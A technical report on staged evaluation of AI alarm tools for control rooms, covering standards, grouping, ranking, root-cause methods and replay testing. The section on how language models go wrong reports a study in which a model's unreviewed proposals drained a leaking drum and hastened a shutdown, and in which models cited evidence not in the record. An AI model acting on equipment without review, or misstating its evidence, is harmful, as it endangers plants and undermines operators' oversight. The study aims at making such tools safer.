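# Moving AI alarm tools from offline trials to supervised use in live control rooms

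## Alarms, operators and the route from trial to live use

A control room is a room where a few operators monitor and control equipment, often spread over hundreds of square kilometres. Water companies, power grids, refineries, railways and emergency services run control rooms, most of them around the clock. Sensors raise an alarm when something looks wrong, and in many control rooms they raise more alarms than the operators can examine. Some operating companies and their software suppliers are now building artificial intelligence (AI) tools that group these alarms, rank them and suggest what to do. Such a tool is a decision aid, meaning software that informs or advises operators but leaves the decision to them. Before using the tool in live operations, its owner needs evidence that it helps operators and will not hide an important alarm. Developers can gather that evidence in stages, starting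 with recorded data and ending with the live system.

### What an operator does with an alarm

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body that writes standards, defines an alarm in *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) as an audible or visible signal that notifies the operator of a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A message that calls for no response is therefore not an alarm, and the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body whose guide many control rooms follow, has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), goes further in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, requiring every alarm to have a defined response and the operator to have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

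The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), models the operator's part as detecting, diagnosing and responding. It helps to split the response further, because a tool may assist with only one part of it. For example, when a low-pressure alarm arrives from a pumping station, the operator notices a tone and a flashing line, and acknowledges the alarm. A burst main, a tripped pump and a broken sensor can all produce the same reading, so the operator checks nearby flows and pressures to diagnose the cause. The operator then decides whether to start a standby pump, send a crew or wait, acts on that decision, and confirms that the pressure is recovering. All of this must happen after the pressure reaches the alarm setpoint, which triggers the signal, and before the consequence begins.

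In this example the operator works through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. For remote sites, OT is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which gathers readings from distant equipment and sends commands back to it. SCADA terminology is still being standardized, and Control Global's *ISA publishes new SCADA systems standard* (2026) reported the first part of a standard on terminology and lifecycles, which covers municipal water among other industries. Sending the crew involves business systems, which are separate from plant control and hold work orders, crew schedules, asset records and customer contacts. An alarm tool may read from all of these, but at first it usually should not have permission to write to them.

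### How many alarms are too many

The published limits are based on how long an operator needs to deal with an alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) assumes that an operator needs ten minutes on average to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading turn round before being ready for another. The target is therefore about one alarm every ten minutes. The centre took its figures from the 2016 edition of the ISA-18.2 standard, from IEC 62682 and from the third edition of the EEMUA 191 guide.

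| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest count in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre's working threshold starts a flood at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends it when the rate falls below five. Flood measures matter because average alarm rates hide the peaks. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system supplier Emerson, notes that a quiet week with one terrible hour can look healthy on average.

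Softwire, which supplies an AI alarm tool, uses a much looser benchmark. Its *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning*, about a project with Northumbrian Water, puts the load at around 45 alarms an hour per operator, "well above the recommended 30". The Maritime Executive's *LR incessant shipboard alarms can be solved with clear safety benefits* (2026), on a study by the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, also presents 30 an hour as the best-practice limit in shoreside industries.

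But 30 alarms an hour is five every ten minutes, which is five times the target and deep in the poor range. Earlier editions of EEMUA 191 called an average of one alarm every two minutes, or 30 an hour, "likely to be over-demanding", and one every five minutes manageable. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), still has a table of long-term average rates and sorts alarm systems into overloaded, reactive, stable and robust. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes both standards as aligned with EEMUA's guide, so a target five times looser in the new edition would be surprising.

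The figure of 30 alarms an hour probably comes from a different measure. The 2009 edition of ISA-18.2 set a target of no more than about 1% of hours containing over 30 alarms. Without the 1%, a level that should almost never be exceeded can be mistaken for a normal hourly rate. This error distorts how tools are judged, because 45 alarms an hour is one and a half times the supposed recommendation but seven and a half times the actual target of six. A tool that cut the load from 45 to 30 would meet the supposed recommendation and still leave the operator overloaded.

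The targets are less firmly established than their wide use suggests. An article in Chemical Engineering notes that plants often copy them straight from the published guidance, and that validating them would take more research on how operators perform. The IChemE Safety Centre derived its benchmarks from large process plants with a central control room and tells other industries to calibrate them. Water is an obvious case for calibration. Matthew Hawkridge, technology chief of the telemetry supplier Ovarro, estimates in *Harnessing data to meet alarm system standard* that a British water utility receives 40,000 to 60,000 SCADA alarms a quarter. That is 18 to 27 an hour for the whole company. One operator handling all of them would be in the poor range, while two sharing them equally would be around its edge. Storms push the count far higher, which a quarterly average doesn't show.

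As of 2026, the current editions are the fourth edition of EEMUA 191 (November 2024), the second edition of IEC 62682 (December 2022) and ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). IEC describes its changes since 2014 as minor. ISA said at the end of 2022 that its committee was beginning a third revision.

### What a flood does to people

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had upset several of the refinery's units that morning, and HSE's investigation found that staff then faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) reports that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes of that period. Even if they shared the alarms equally, each operator had about 125 per ten minutes,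 compared with a flood threshold of ten.

At that rate, operators spend all their time acknowledging alarms, and the later steps, including diagnosis and decision, suffer. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes failures in both. Operators started their diagnosis from a false reading, because the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The screens gave no overview of the process that might have helped them work out the contradiction. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

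The investigation blamed poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had assessed, as well as the alarms. This limits what the accident can prove about alarm tools. Software that sorted the 275 alarms into a few groups might have given the operators time to think, but it would have relied on the same false reading of the valve's position. To detect the error, it would have had to compare that reading with the flows around the valve.

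Alarm floods can also lead people to stop paying attention to alarms. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) reports that researchers from Lloyd's Register and two Danish universities counted 163 alarms in two hours and 41 minutes on the bridge of a cruise ship during a midnight passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. Asked afterwards, the officers guessed 50 to 70. They had mostly navigated by looking out of the windows, while almost all the alarms came from the radar and the electronic chart. This was one passage on one ship, and looking out of the window is good seamanship, but it fits the IChemE Safety Centre's warning that operators in an upset will abandon a poor alarm system and look for the cause by other means. A control room operator a hundred kilometres from a pump cannot check it by eye.

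### The alarm lifecycle, and where an AI tool enters it

Long before anyone proposed machine learning for the purpose, the standards had a method for getting alarm numbers down. IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 set it out as a lifecycle with ten lettered stages:

- A, philosophy: a document that fixes definitions, roles, priorities and performance targets.
- B, identification: finding possible alarms, for instance from hazard studies.
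- C, rationalisation: checking each candidate against the philosophy, giving it a priority and recording why it exists.
- D, detailed design, and E, implementation: configuring the alarm, testing it and training operators.
- F, operation, and G, maintenance: use and upkeep, including repair and periodic tests.
- H, monitoring and assessment: measuring the system and comparing the results with its targets.
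- I, management of change: review and approval of every alteration.
- J, audit: a wider check that also covers the working practices around the system.

The stages form loops. Faulty alarms found during monitoring go to maintenance, badly designed ones go to management of change, and an audit can prompt a review of the alarm philosophy. An existing plant can start at the philosophy, monitoring or audit stage. ISA insists on continuing measurement because even a well-designed system can perform badly once it is running, and a good one gets worse as sensors and process conditions change.

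Rationalisation often begins with fixing "bad actors", alarms that repeat frequently and needlessly. This is the cheapest part of the method and the most relevant to anyone thinking of buying an AI tool. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues examined machinery alarms on eleven ships and found that the ten most frequent alarms made up between 12% and 90% of the load, with a median of 33%. IEC 62682 recommends no more than 5%. On the worst of those ships, repairing or retuning ten alarms could remove most of the alarm load without AI. An AI tool tested on a neglected alarm system can therefore look impressive for reducing alarms that a technician could have fixed from a list of the most frequent ones. A fair comparison sets the tool against the same system with its bad actors already fixed.

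After the clean-up, the remaining floods are those in which every alarm is genuine and most share one cause. The case for software is stronger for these floods, and the guidance allows for it. IEC 62682 has a chapter on "enhanced and advanced" alarming, with rules based on logic and process models. EEMUA's guide has an appendix on intelligent fault detection that includes pattern recognition and neural networks, the methods behind most current AI.

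Even where the guidance leaves room for AI tools, a tool that changes which alarms reach the operator changes the alarm system, so it belongs under management of change like any other alteration. The IChemE Safety Centre defines suppression as preventing an active alarm from being announced to the operator. A tool that hides "duplicates" is therefore suppressing alarms, even if its menu calls the function something else. Under IEC 62682, plants monitor for unauthorised suppression. Grouping alarms while keeping each original one click away is a milder intervention, but it still affects which alarm the operator reads first.

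### Which part of the job the tool takes over

The word "automated" is too broad to describe these differences. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree, independently of the others. The model suits control rooms because SCADA has already automated most of the gathering, while a person does much of the analysis and choosing.

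An alarm tool works mainly on the second function, analysis. For example, it may group twenty alarms under a likely cause and rank the groups. It enters the third function when it recommends sending a crew to a particular valve. Drafting the work order begins the fourth, and sending a command to the valve would be fully within it. Two products sold under the same description can therefore differ greatly in which of the operator's tasks they take over.

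The paper used a ten-point scale for the choice of action. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one option, at level five it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. For supervised tools, the important difference is between levels five and six. If an operator is busy, distracted or out of the room and doesn't respond, the action is stopped at level five but goes ahead at level six. Operators have the least time to respond during an alarm flood.

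Human in the loop, as used here, means an arrangement on the safe side of that line, in which the tool's output has no effect until a person acts on it or approves it. This covers effects on equipment and on records in other systems, but not effects on attention. If the tool ranks a genuine chlorine alarm fortieth, the alarm may go unread even though nobody has approved anything and no command has gone out. This is a miss, meaning an alarm or event that needed action but that the tool hid, ranked too low or failed to flag. Keeping a person in the loop guards well against bad suggestions, which the person can see and refuse. It guards poorly against misses, because the person may have nothing to refuse, so evidence about misses has to come from testing.

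### The stages of testing

Each stage below gives the tool more contact with live operations or with the people who run them.

| Stage | Data used | Who sees the output | What the tool can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline trial | Recorded alarms | Developers and reviewers | Nothing live |
| Simulator trial | A simulated plant or network | Operators taking part in the trial | The simulation only |
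| Shadow running | Live alarms | Evaluators, but not the operators on duty | Nothing live |
| Supervised live use | Live alarms | Operators on duty | What operators notice and decide |
| Connected use | Live alarms and data from other systems | Operators and other staff | Whatever its permissions allow, once a person approves |

The offline trial has a precedent in ordinary alarm work. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests judging a proposed rationalisation by working out how the past month or year of alarms would have looked with the changes in place. An AI tool can be tested the same way at little cost and with no risk to the plant. But the operators in the recording were responding to the old alarm list, so a replay can't show what they would have done with the new one. A simulator trial can show how operators respond to the tool, but the plant is artificial and the operators know they are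 in a test. Shadow running uses the real plant, with its broken sensors and half-finished maintenance, but doesn't show how operators would react to the tool. Supervised live use is the only stage that tests the tool with both real alarms and the people on duty.

There should be a gate between each stage and the next, where named people judge the evidence against criteria set beforehand. The largest step in the table is from shadow running to supervised live use, when the software begins to influence what an operator looks at first. This step is easy to overlook because the software and the data it reads stay the same, and no new cable or permission is needed.

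## How a learned alarm tool groups, ranks and explains alarms

A typical tool cleans the alarm stream, cuts it into time windows, groups alarms that seem to belong together, ranks the groups, estimates a cause and presents its advice. These steps affect what an operator looks at first, and any of them can hide an important alarm. Some steps use fixed rules, while others use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples.

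In an invented example, the duty pump at a water company's Hillside pumping station fails at 02:14, raising 20 alarms over the next eight minutes. They are the pump's trip signal, a motor overload, low flow and low pressure at the station outlet, low inflow at the reservoir the pump fills, a booster pump stopping for lack of inlet pressure, and 14 low-pressure alarms from the mains in between. At 02:19 an analyser at the Eastfield treatment works, which supplies a different part of the company's area, raises a low-chlorine alarm, which means Eastfield may be sending out water without enough disinfectant. The two events are unrelated, so the operator should see two items.

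### Cleaning the stream and finding the flood

The raw log for those minutes has 34 entries, because one pressure sensor is hovering around its limit and has raised the same alarm 14 times. Engineers call this chattering, and a simple rule removes most of it. In *Defining and Validating Similarity Measures for Industrial Alarm Flood Analysis*, Fullen, Schüller and Niggemann merged repeats of the same alarm type that came within a minute of each other. This cut a 25-day factory log from about 15,000 entries to 11,500 without any machine learning. The same rule reduces the invented log to 21 alarms.

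Stale alarms, which have stood on the list for days, need more care. Hillside has a three-week-old one that reads "standby pump unavailable". If a tool deleted it, the operator would lose the explanation for why no standby pump started tonight. It is safer to move stale alarms off the main list but keep them available to the later steps. Fullen and colleagues similarly counted an earlier alarm as part of a flood if it was still active when the flood began, because the root cause may well come before the flood.

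The tool then has to decide where a flood starts and stops. Fullen and colleagues used the same start and end thresholds as the IChemE Safety Centre and found 166 floods in the factory log. The method they built on ended a flood only when the alarm rate fell to zero. On their log, that produced a few floods lasting days or weeks, which would be no use to an operator. In water networks, a remote site on a slow link may also deliver its alarms minutes late, so the tool should sort alarms by when they occurred, if the site records that, rather than by when they arrived.

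### Grouping without burying the critical alarm

The company's 21 alarms in ten minutes are an alarm flood. A tool that groups alarms by time alone puts all 21 into one item, headed "Hillside pump failure". It groups 20 of them (95%) correctly, but the chlorine alarm doesn't belong there and counts as a miss, because it is hidden in the middle of the list behind that heading.

Network topology, a map of which assets feed, power or control which others, prevents this mistake. The tool groups two alarms only if they are close in time and a fault could travel between their assets. No pipe or cable links Hillside to Eastfield, so the tool lists the chlorine alarm as a separate item. This depends on an accurate map, and crews open and close valves without always updating the records. The map may also link two distant sites because they share a telemetry hub. If the chlorine analyser had been at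 Hillside, topology would have given no reason to separate the two.

A protected-alarm rule covers those cases by always showing certain alarms separately, whatever group the software would put them in. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a comparable rule at a US physics laboratory, where the ICARUS alarm system notifies staff of critical alarms immediately at any hour but holds non-critical ones until business hours.

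| Grouping rule | Items on the screen | Where the chlorine alarm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 1 | Inside the pump item |
| Time and network topology | 2 | As its own item, if the map is right |
| Time, with chlorine protected | 2 | As its own item, whatever the map shows |

The two safeguards work best together, because topology also separates unrelated faults whose alarms nobody thought to protect. The protected list should come from the alarm rationalisation, and the learned part of the tool should not be able to change it. The list also has to stay short. If it includes a fifth of all alarms, a large flood will produce a flood of protected alarms.

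### Comparing tonight's flood with earlier ones

Once the tool has a group, it can search the log for earlier floods that look similar and show what fixed them. The simplest comparison ignores order and counts shared alarm types. For floods A and B, the Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of alarm types that occur in both floods divided by the number that occur in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

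Suppose the Hillside pump also failed in March, raising 18 alarm types, of which 16 recur tonight. The two floods have 22 types between them, so their similarity is 16/22, or 0.73. If the tool has grouped alarms by time alone, tonight's flood also contains the chlorine alarm. The similarity then falls only to 16/23, or 0.70, because one alarm has little effect on a measure of overall resemblance, however serious that alarm is. Fullen and colleagues counted two floods as alike only if their similarity was above 0.6, and both figures are. The tool would therefore report a familiar pump failure and include the chlorine alarm in it.

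Sequence alignment takes order into account. A basic version, the Levenshtein distance, counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one sequence into another. The software works it out for the first *i* alarms of one flood and the first *j* of the other, building up from shorter sequences:

d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here *c* is 0 if the two latest alarms match and 1 if they don't. When one sequence is empty, the distance is the length of the other. An alignment also records the steps taken, as *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020) explains, so a screen can show the operator which alarms matched.

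Comparing the order of alarms can also mislead, because the same fault could easily produce both "pump trip, low flow, low pressure" and "pump trip, low pressure, low flow". The Jaccard similarity of these two floods is a perfect 1, but their Levenshtein distance is 2 out of a possible 3. Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, review a widely used compromise, a modified Smith–Waterman alignment algorithm that tolerates swaps between alarms close together in time. However, it penalises differences in the number of alarms, so a few irrelevant ones can spoil a match.

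Manca and Fay's own method runs many small pattern filters over the on-off history of every alarm, which captures how long alarms last as well as which ones occur. It also repeats the classification at ten-minute intervals as the flood develops, since an operator needs an answer before the flood is over. To test it, they withheld one class of flood at a time from training, then checked whether the software recognised that class as new. They scored the results by balanced accuracy:

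balanced accuracy = (share of known floods classified correctly + share of new floods recognised as new) / 2

A tool that assigns every alarm flood to a known class can't score above 50%, however good its matching. This penalty is sensible because showing an operator the remedy for the wrong fault may be worse than showing nothing.

The method outperformed four published methods and two guessing baselines on 310 alarm sequences from a simulated chemical plant, whose alarm system followed the standards and had no chattering alarms. Manca and Fay used a simulation because companies are reluctant to release their data and nobody can safely stage serious faults in a working plant. Fullen and colleagues instead used a real factory log, which had no expert labels. They could therefore test whether their clusters stayed stable when they altered the floods slightly, but not whether the clusters were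 correct.

### Ranking the groups

A tool can rank groups by the expected cost of leaving them alone:

score = probability that the group needs action now × cost of not acting

A classifier, which is software that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories, can estimate the probability, but people have to supply the cost.

Suppose the pump group has a 0.95 probability of being genuine and a severity of 20 units, which gives a score of 0.95 × 20 = 19. Letting undisinfected water out would be much worse, at 100 units. But chlorine analysers drift, and only one of the last ten low-chlorine alarms was genuine, so the chlorine alarm scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and ranks below the pump group. If the training data had included one more genuine alarm among those ten, the chlorine alarm would score 20 and rank first.

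Serious alarms are usually rare, so this weakness affects the alarms that matter most. Manca and Fay had between 3 and 48 examples per class and generated synthetic ones to even out the numbers. This stops the classifier from favouring common faults, but it adds no information about what rare ones look like. If developers label ignored alarms as needing no action, the classifier also learns to give low ranks to alarms like those that operators overlooked in past floods. A learned score is therefore better suited to ordering the unprotected groups, below whatever the protected-alarm rule has put at the top.

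### Finding the probable cause

The pump item still needs a diagnosis. A common approach uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one alarm type to another means that the first can cause the second. *EvoCause* (2026), which uses alarms from a telecommunications network, keeps only the currently active alarms and the arrows between them, then treats every alarm with no incoming arrow as a root cause. At Hillside, the arrows run from the motor overload to the pump trip, then to low flow and the pressure alarms, so this rule identifies the overload as a root cause. The chlorine alarm has no incoming arrow either, so the rule returns two root causes, even if an earlier step put all 21 alarms in one group.

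This method depends on correct arrows and complete signals. A false arrow from the pump trip to low chlorine would hide the chlorine alarm again, and if the overload signal never reached the control room, the rule would blame the pump trip. Engineers can draw the graph from their knowledge of the plant. Song, Reinartz and colleagues do this in *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants*, using a model of what each part of the plant is for. Software can also learn the graph from the log. *EvoCause* combines the log with incidents in which experts have marked the true causes.

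Learning from the log alone is riskier, because an alarm that regularly comes before another does not always cause it. *LMT* (2026) learned a graph from the text of alarms on a manufacturing machine and found that alarms at the test site tended to come before alarms elsewhere. Some of those later alarms may have come from the machine stopping and restarting itself after the first fault. Engineers had no true graph to compare with the learned one, so they could only judge whether its arrows looked plausible.

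A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the arrows. Its basic calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(cause | alarms) = P(alarms | cause) × P(cause) / P(alarms)

Suppose Hillside's own signals fail to arrive, and the operator sees only low-pressure and low-flow alarms further down the main. Based on the company's records, the prior chances are 50% for a pump trip, 40% for a burst main and 10% for a faulty sensor. A pump trip produces this pair of alarms 90% of the time. A burst usually raises the flow upstream of the break, so it produces the pair only 5% of the time, and a sensor fault does so 10% of the time. Multiplying each cause's prior chance by how often it produces the pair gives 0.45, 0.02 and 0.01, which sum to 0.48. Dividing each by that sum gives 94% for the pump trip, 4% for the burst and 2% for the sensor fault.

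The probabilities of the listed causes always add up to 100%, even when the true cause is missing from the list. If a contractor has closed a valve by mistake and the list doesn't include that error, the tool could still report a pump trip with, say, 94% confidence. Adding an "unknown cause" entry helps, but somebody has to choose its probability. Adding decisions and costs to such a network turns it into an influence diagram, which researchers have tried as an operator aid in a simulator.

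Recent results for cause-finding look strong, provided that the graph is right. In *MATERO-RCA*, Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026) compared eleven methods, including their own, by F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that falls when a method misses true causes or names false ones. Averaged over five groups of test data, their method scored 98%, the next best 90% and the weakest 35%. One group combined recordings of a real machine in normal operation with faults produced on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, where real control equipment runs against a simulated machine. Scores on that group ranged from 63% to 100%. A method that does well on one plant may still do poorly on another, since one method scored 81% on the machine data but 0% on a synthetic set in which equipment responded to commands with varying delays.

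Tao and colleagues also let the software distinguish a fault that spreads physically from one that affects only a recorded reading. The operators at Milford Haven needed this distinction when their screens showed a closed valve as open. The method named exactly the right set of causes in all but nine of 345 events. In seven of the nine, the equipment behaved in ways absent from the training data, and the method found the true causes but added a neighbouring one, which is an error operators can tolerate. However, every test event came with a prepared causal graph of a quality that few water companies have, and Tao and colleagues list errors in the graph among the reasons for the remaining failures.

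### What a language model adds

A large language model is software trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. In an alarm tool, it usually runs after the steps that detect and group alarms. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical method to detect faults in a simulated chemical plant and pick out the readings that had changed most. A language model then explained the fault from those readings. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (2026), a language model coordinates several diagnostic programs.

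A language model mainly adds access to written knowledge. Most tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's input along with the question. For the Hillside failure, the software might retrieve the restart procedure, the March incident report and the three-week-old standby alarm. The model could then write: "Duty pump tripped on motor overload at 02:14. No standby pump available. In March the crew found a blocked impeller. Suggest sending a crew; check reservoir level." An operator could assemble the same facts, but not quickly during an alarm flood.

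The documents can also be structured data. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) stores its simulated plant as a knowledge graph, with 680 items and 1,157 links between equipment, alarms, faults and permitted actions. The search starts from the three most likely faults and the active alarms, then follows the links one step outwards, so the model receives a small, relevant part of the plant's description. *Safety System Complexity* (Parham, 2026) describes a case study in which language models connected plant diagrams, asset registers and incident reports and identified where those records disagreed, with each answer traceable to its evidence.

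Commercial versions already exist. Emerson promises that its *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026) will condense alarm floods into prioritised summaries "with root causes highlighted". Because this is a seller's claim, buyers should ask how often the highlighted causes were right.

In one of the few measurements of this, Vyas and Mercangöz gave the same evidence to three diagnosers in 20 fault scenarios. A simple rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, GPT-5 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, in 15, and the somewhat larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three had a true fault among their top three suggestions in every scenario. On these figures, a small language model barely improves on a well-made set of rules, and a screen that shows three candidate causes is much safer than one that shows a single answer.

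Stronger models would probably do better, but many control rooms can't use them. Their networks are isolated from outside providers, so the model has to run on local hardware, which favours smaller models. Emerson's product runs on the customer's own processors inside a closed network.

### How language models go wrong

A language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not the evidence supports it. In some of Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, the model had to cite a trusted record of measurements and alarms for each proposal. Software rejected some proposals because they cited evidence that was not in the record. This check takes little computing and doesn't need a model to review the answer. It can't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from real evidence, though, and most of the diagnostic errors in the study were wrong conclusions of this kind, in which the model confused faults with similar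 early symptoms.

The tool may also name the wrong equipment. A plant may have pumps P-101A and P-101B, and a water company may have a "Pump 1" at every station. Vyas and Mercangöz's software rejected any command that named equipment the plant didn't have, but a command for a real pump at the wrong site would pass that check. The advice should therefore show the asset's full identity and location, taken from the asset register rather than written by the model.

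The model can also suggest a harmful action. In one scenario, a drum that holds liquid from a distillation column was leaking. The model proposed lowering the drum's target level, which made the controller draw off more liquid. The plant shut down at about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 if nobody had intervened. No person reviewed the proposal, and an experienced operator might well have refused it. Extra information did not reliably prevent such proposals. In several further trials, both GPT-5 models kept proposing actions that drained the drum, even though the description they were given included the falling level.

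Asking a second language model to review the first doesn't reliably help either. With no intervention, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In one set of runs, applying GPT-5 nano's proposals unchecked reduced the number of stops to 9, but adding a language model as reviewer raised it to 11. Fixed checks on authority, evidence and procedure reduced it to 5, as did simulating each proposal before applying it. In another set of runs, with different rules for when the model acted, the reviewer helped slightly, and the fixed checks again gave the best result for GPT-5 nano. The comparison didn't include a human operator, so it can't show whether the model would do better than ordinary staff.

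A language model's answers can also vary between runs, because it often chooses words partly at random. Small changes in the input, such as the order of two alarms, may also change the conclusion. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each main combination once, so their results don't show how much the answers vary. A company can measure this by replaying one recorded alarm flood 20 times and counting the different causes in the answers.

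Decisions took between 8 and 405 seconds on average, depending on the model and the checks, and the researchers paused the simulated plant during each decision. At Milford Haven's alarm rate, each operator would have received more than 80 further alarms in 405 seconds.

### The assistant for CERN's ALICE detector

ALICE is a large experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) detects collisions and signals the rest of the experiment when to record, so ALICE can't collect physics data without it. Operators watch FIT around the clock through SCADA screens and follow written procedures when an alarm appears. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language-model assistant to help these operators.

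Simple statistics and rules from the existing alarm logic detect anomalies, which the software groups into incidents. A separate classifier, trained on past incidents labelled by experts, then marks each incident as information, warning or critical. This is the most sensitive step, so the design keeps the language model out of it. The language model uses the label to word and order its recommendations but can't change it. This prevents a persuasive explanation from downgrading a critical incident, though the classifier may still mislabel one.

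The assistant retrieves only from approved sources, such as procedures and selected logbook entries. Experts give each document a period of validity and retire it when a newer procedure replaces it. Every answer shows the document's identity, version and date, so an operator can notice when advice is based on an old procedure. In the first pilot, the assistant would run on an isolated network and could read data but not issue commands. Later versions might offer a few pre-approved commands, and an operator would have to confirm each one.

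All of this is a plan, and Mermer and colleagues report no test results. They intend to start with laboratory tests and then run a pilot in FIT's control system, where they would measure the accuracy of recommendations, the time to diagnose a fault, response times, and operators' workload and trust.

Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. To measure accuracy, operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, but someone who has just followed a suggestion is not an independent judge of it. The team also hopes for fewer manual interventions per shift, but a drop could mean either that the assistant saved operators work or that they missed faults that needed action. None of the planned measures counts missed faults directly.

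## Offline trials on recorded alarms

An offline trial runs the tool on alarms that a control room has already dealt with. Evaluators know how each incident ended, so they can count the important alarms the tool would have hidden. They usually use replay testing, in which software feeds an old log to the tool in order, as if the alarms were arriving for the first time.

### Replaying the log

Suppose the water company with the Hillside pump has two years of recorded alarms and splits them by date. Developers train the tool on the first 18 months and adjust its settings on the next three. Evaluators keep the last three months for the test.

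Developers of machine-learning software often split their data at random instead, but with alarms this makes the results look too good. If the company held back a random fifth of its log, about 16 of the Hillside failure's 20 alarms would go into training and four into the test, so the tool would be tested on a flood it had already been trained on. Splitting by date keeps each incident entirely in the training data or entirely in the test, as long as the dividing date doesn't fall in the middle of a flood. It also resembles real use, because a tool trained on last year's alarms has to work with the pumps and sensors that engineers have added since.

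At each point in the replay, the tool should receive only the data that had reached the control room by then. Evaluators record what its screen would have shown minute by minute, because a correct answer can come too late. If the tool first puts Eastfield's low-chlorine alarm in the pump group and separates it only 40 minutes later, the final screen is correct, but the operator may have had too little time left to respond. Evaluators should set the acceptable delay for each alarm beforehand, using the response times recorded during rationalisation.

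For a fair comparison, they should also run the same three months through the company's existing alarm rules, with the bad actors fixed and repeats merged.

### How later information gets into the test

Data leakage happens when a test gives the tool information it wouldn't have in real use. Alarm records are prone to it because people and software keep adding to them after the event.

| Record | What it can reveal too early | How to prevent this |
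|---|---|---|
| Alarm log | How long the alarm lasted | Withhold the clearing time until the replay reaches it |
| Work orders | The fault that the crew found | Show each order as it stood at that moment |
| Incident reports | The diagnosis and the remedy | Remove reports written later |
| Network map | Repairs and connections made since | Use a copy saved at the time |

Incident reports matter most for tools that use a language model with a document store. If the store contains the report on the incident evaluators are replaying, the tool can look up the cause and present it as a diagnosis. The trial result will look excellent, but the tool will do much worse on a new fault.

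Developers can also cause leakage by repeating a test. If they run the tool on the final three months, correct its mistakes and run it again, they gradually fit it to those months. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the test data away from the developers and running the final version once. Any later version needs to be tested on a new section of the log.

### Deciding which alarms needed action

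To count misses, evaluators need a list of the alarms that needed action. The log records what operators did, but during an alarm flood they may not have seen every alarm that needed action. Experienced operators therefore have to label past alarms, without seeing how the tool handled them.

Operators who label the same alarms will disagree about some of them. Suppose two operators separately label the same 1,000 alarms and each marks 20 as needing action, but only 12 appear on both lists. They give the same answer for 984 alarms, or 98.4%, but that figure is high because almost all of those alarms obviously needed no action. Of the 28 alarms that at least one operator marked, they agree on fewer than half.

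If the tool properly displays all 12 agreed alarms but fails to properly display seven of the 16 disputed ones, its miss rate is zero on the strict list and 25% on the wide one. It is safer to treat a disputed alarm as needing action until a third person settles the dispute. Some disputes will come from faults in the alarm system, because two experienced operators shouldn't disagree about an alarm with a clearly defined response.

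Hindsight distorts labels too. An operator who knows that a main burst at 03:00 will find warnings in the alarms from 02:30. Evaluators can reduce this effect by showing labellers the log only up to each alarm, recording their answer, and then revealing what happened and asking again. If the two answers differ, both are worth keeping. The tool should have placed an alarm near the top of the screen if labellers judged it urgent before they knew the outcome. Alarms they judged important only afterwards are a harder test, and a tool that misses one has done no worse than a competent person.

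Labelling 40,000 alarms at 30 seconds each would take one person about 333 hours. Labelling a random sample is faster, but if one alarm in 200 needs action, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about five that do. Evaluators can start instead with known incidents found in work orders, customer complaints and reports to regulators, then add a random sample of alarms that nobody acted on. Without that sample, the test would leave out alarms that operators overlooked.

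### A large reduction and four buried alarms

Suppose the final three months contain 40,000 alarms, a plausible total for a British water utility by Hawkridge's estimate, and 200 of them needed action. The AI tool reduces these to 10,000 items, but it buries four of the 200 that needed action, either in groups with the wrong heading or far down the list.

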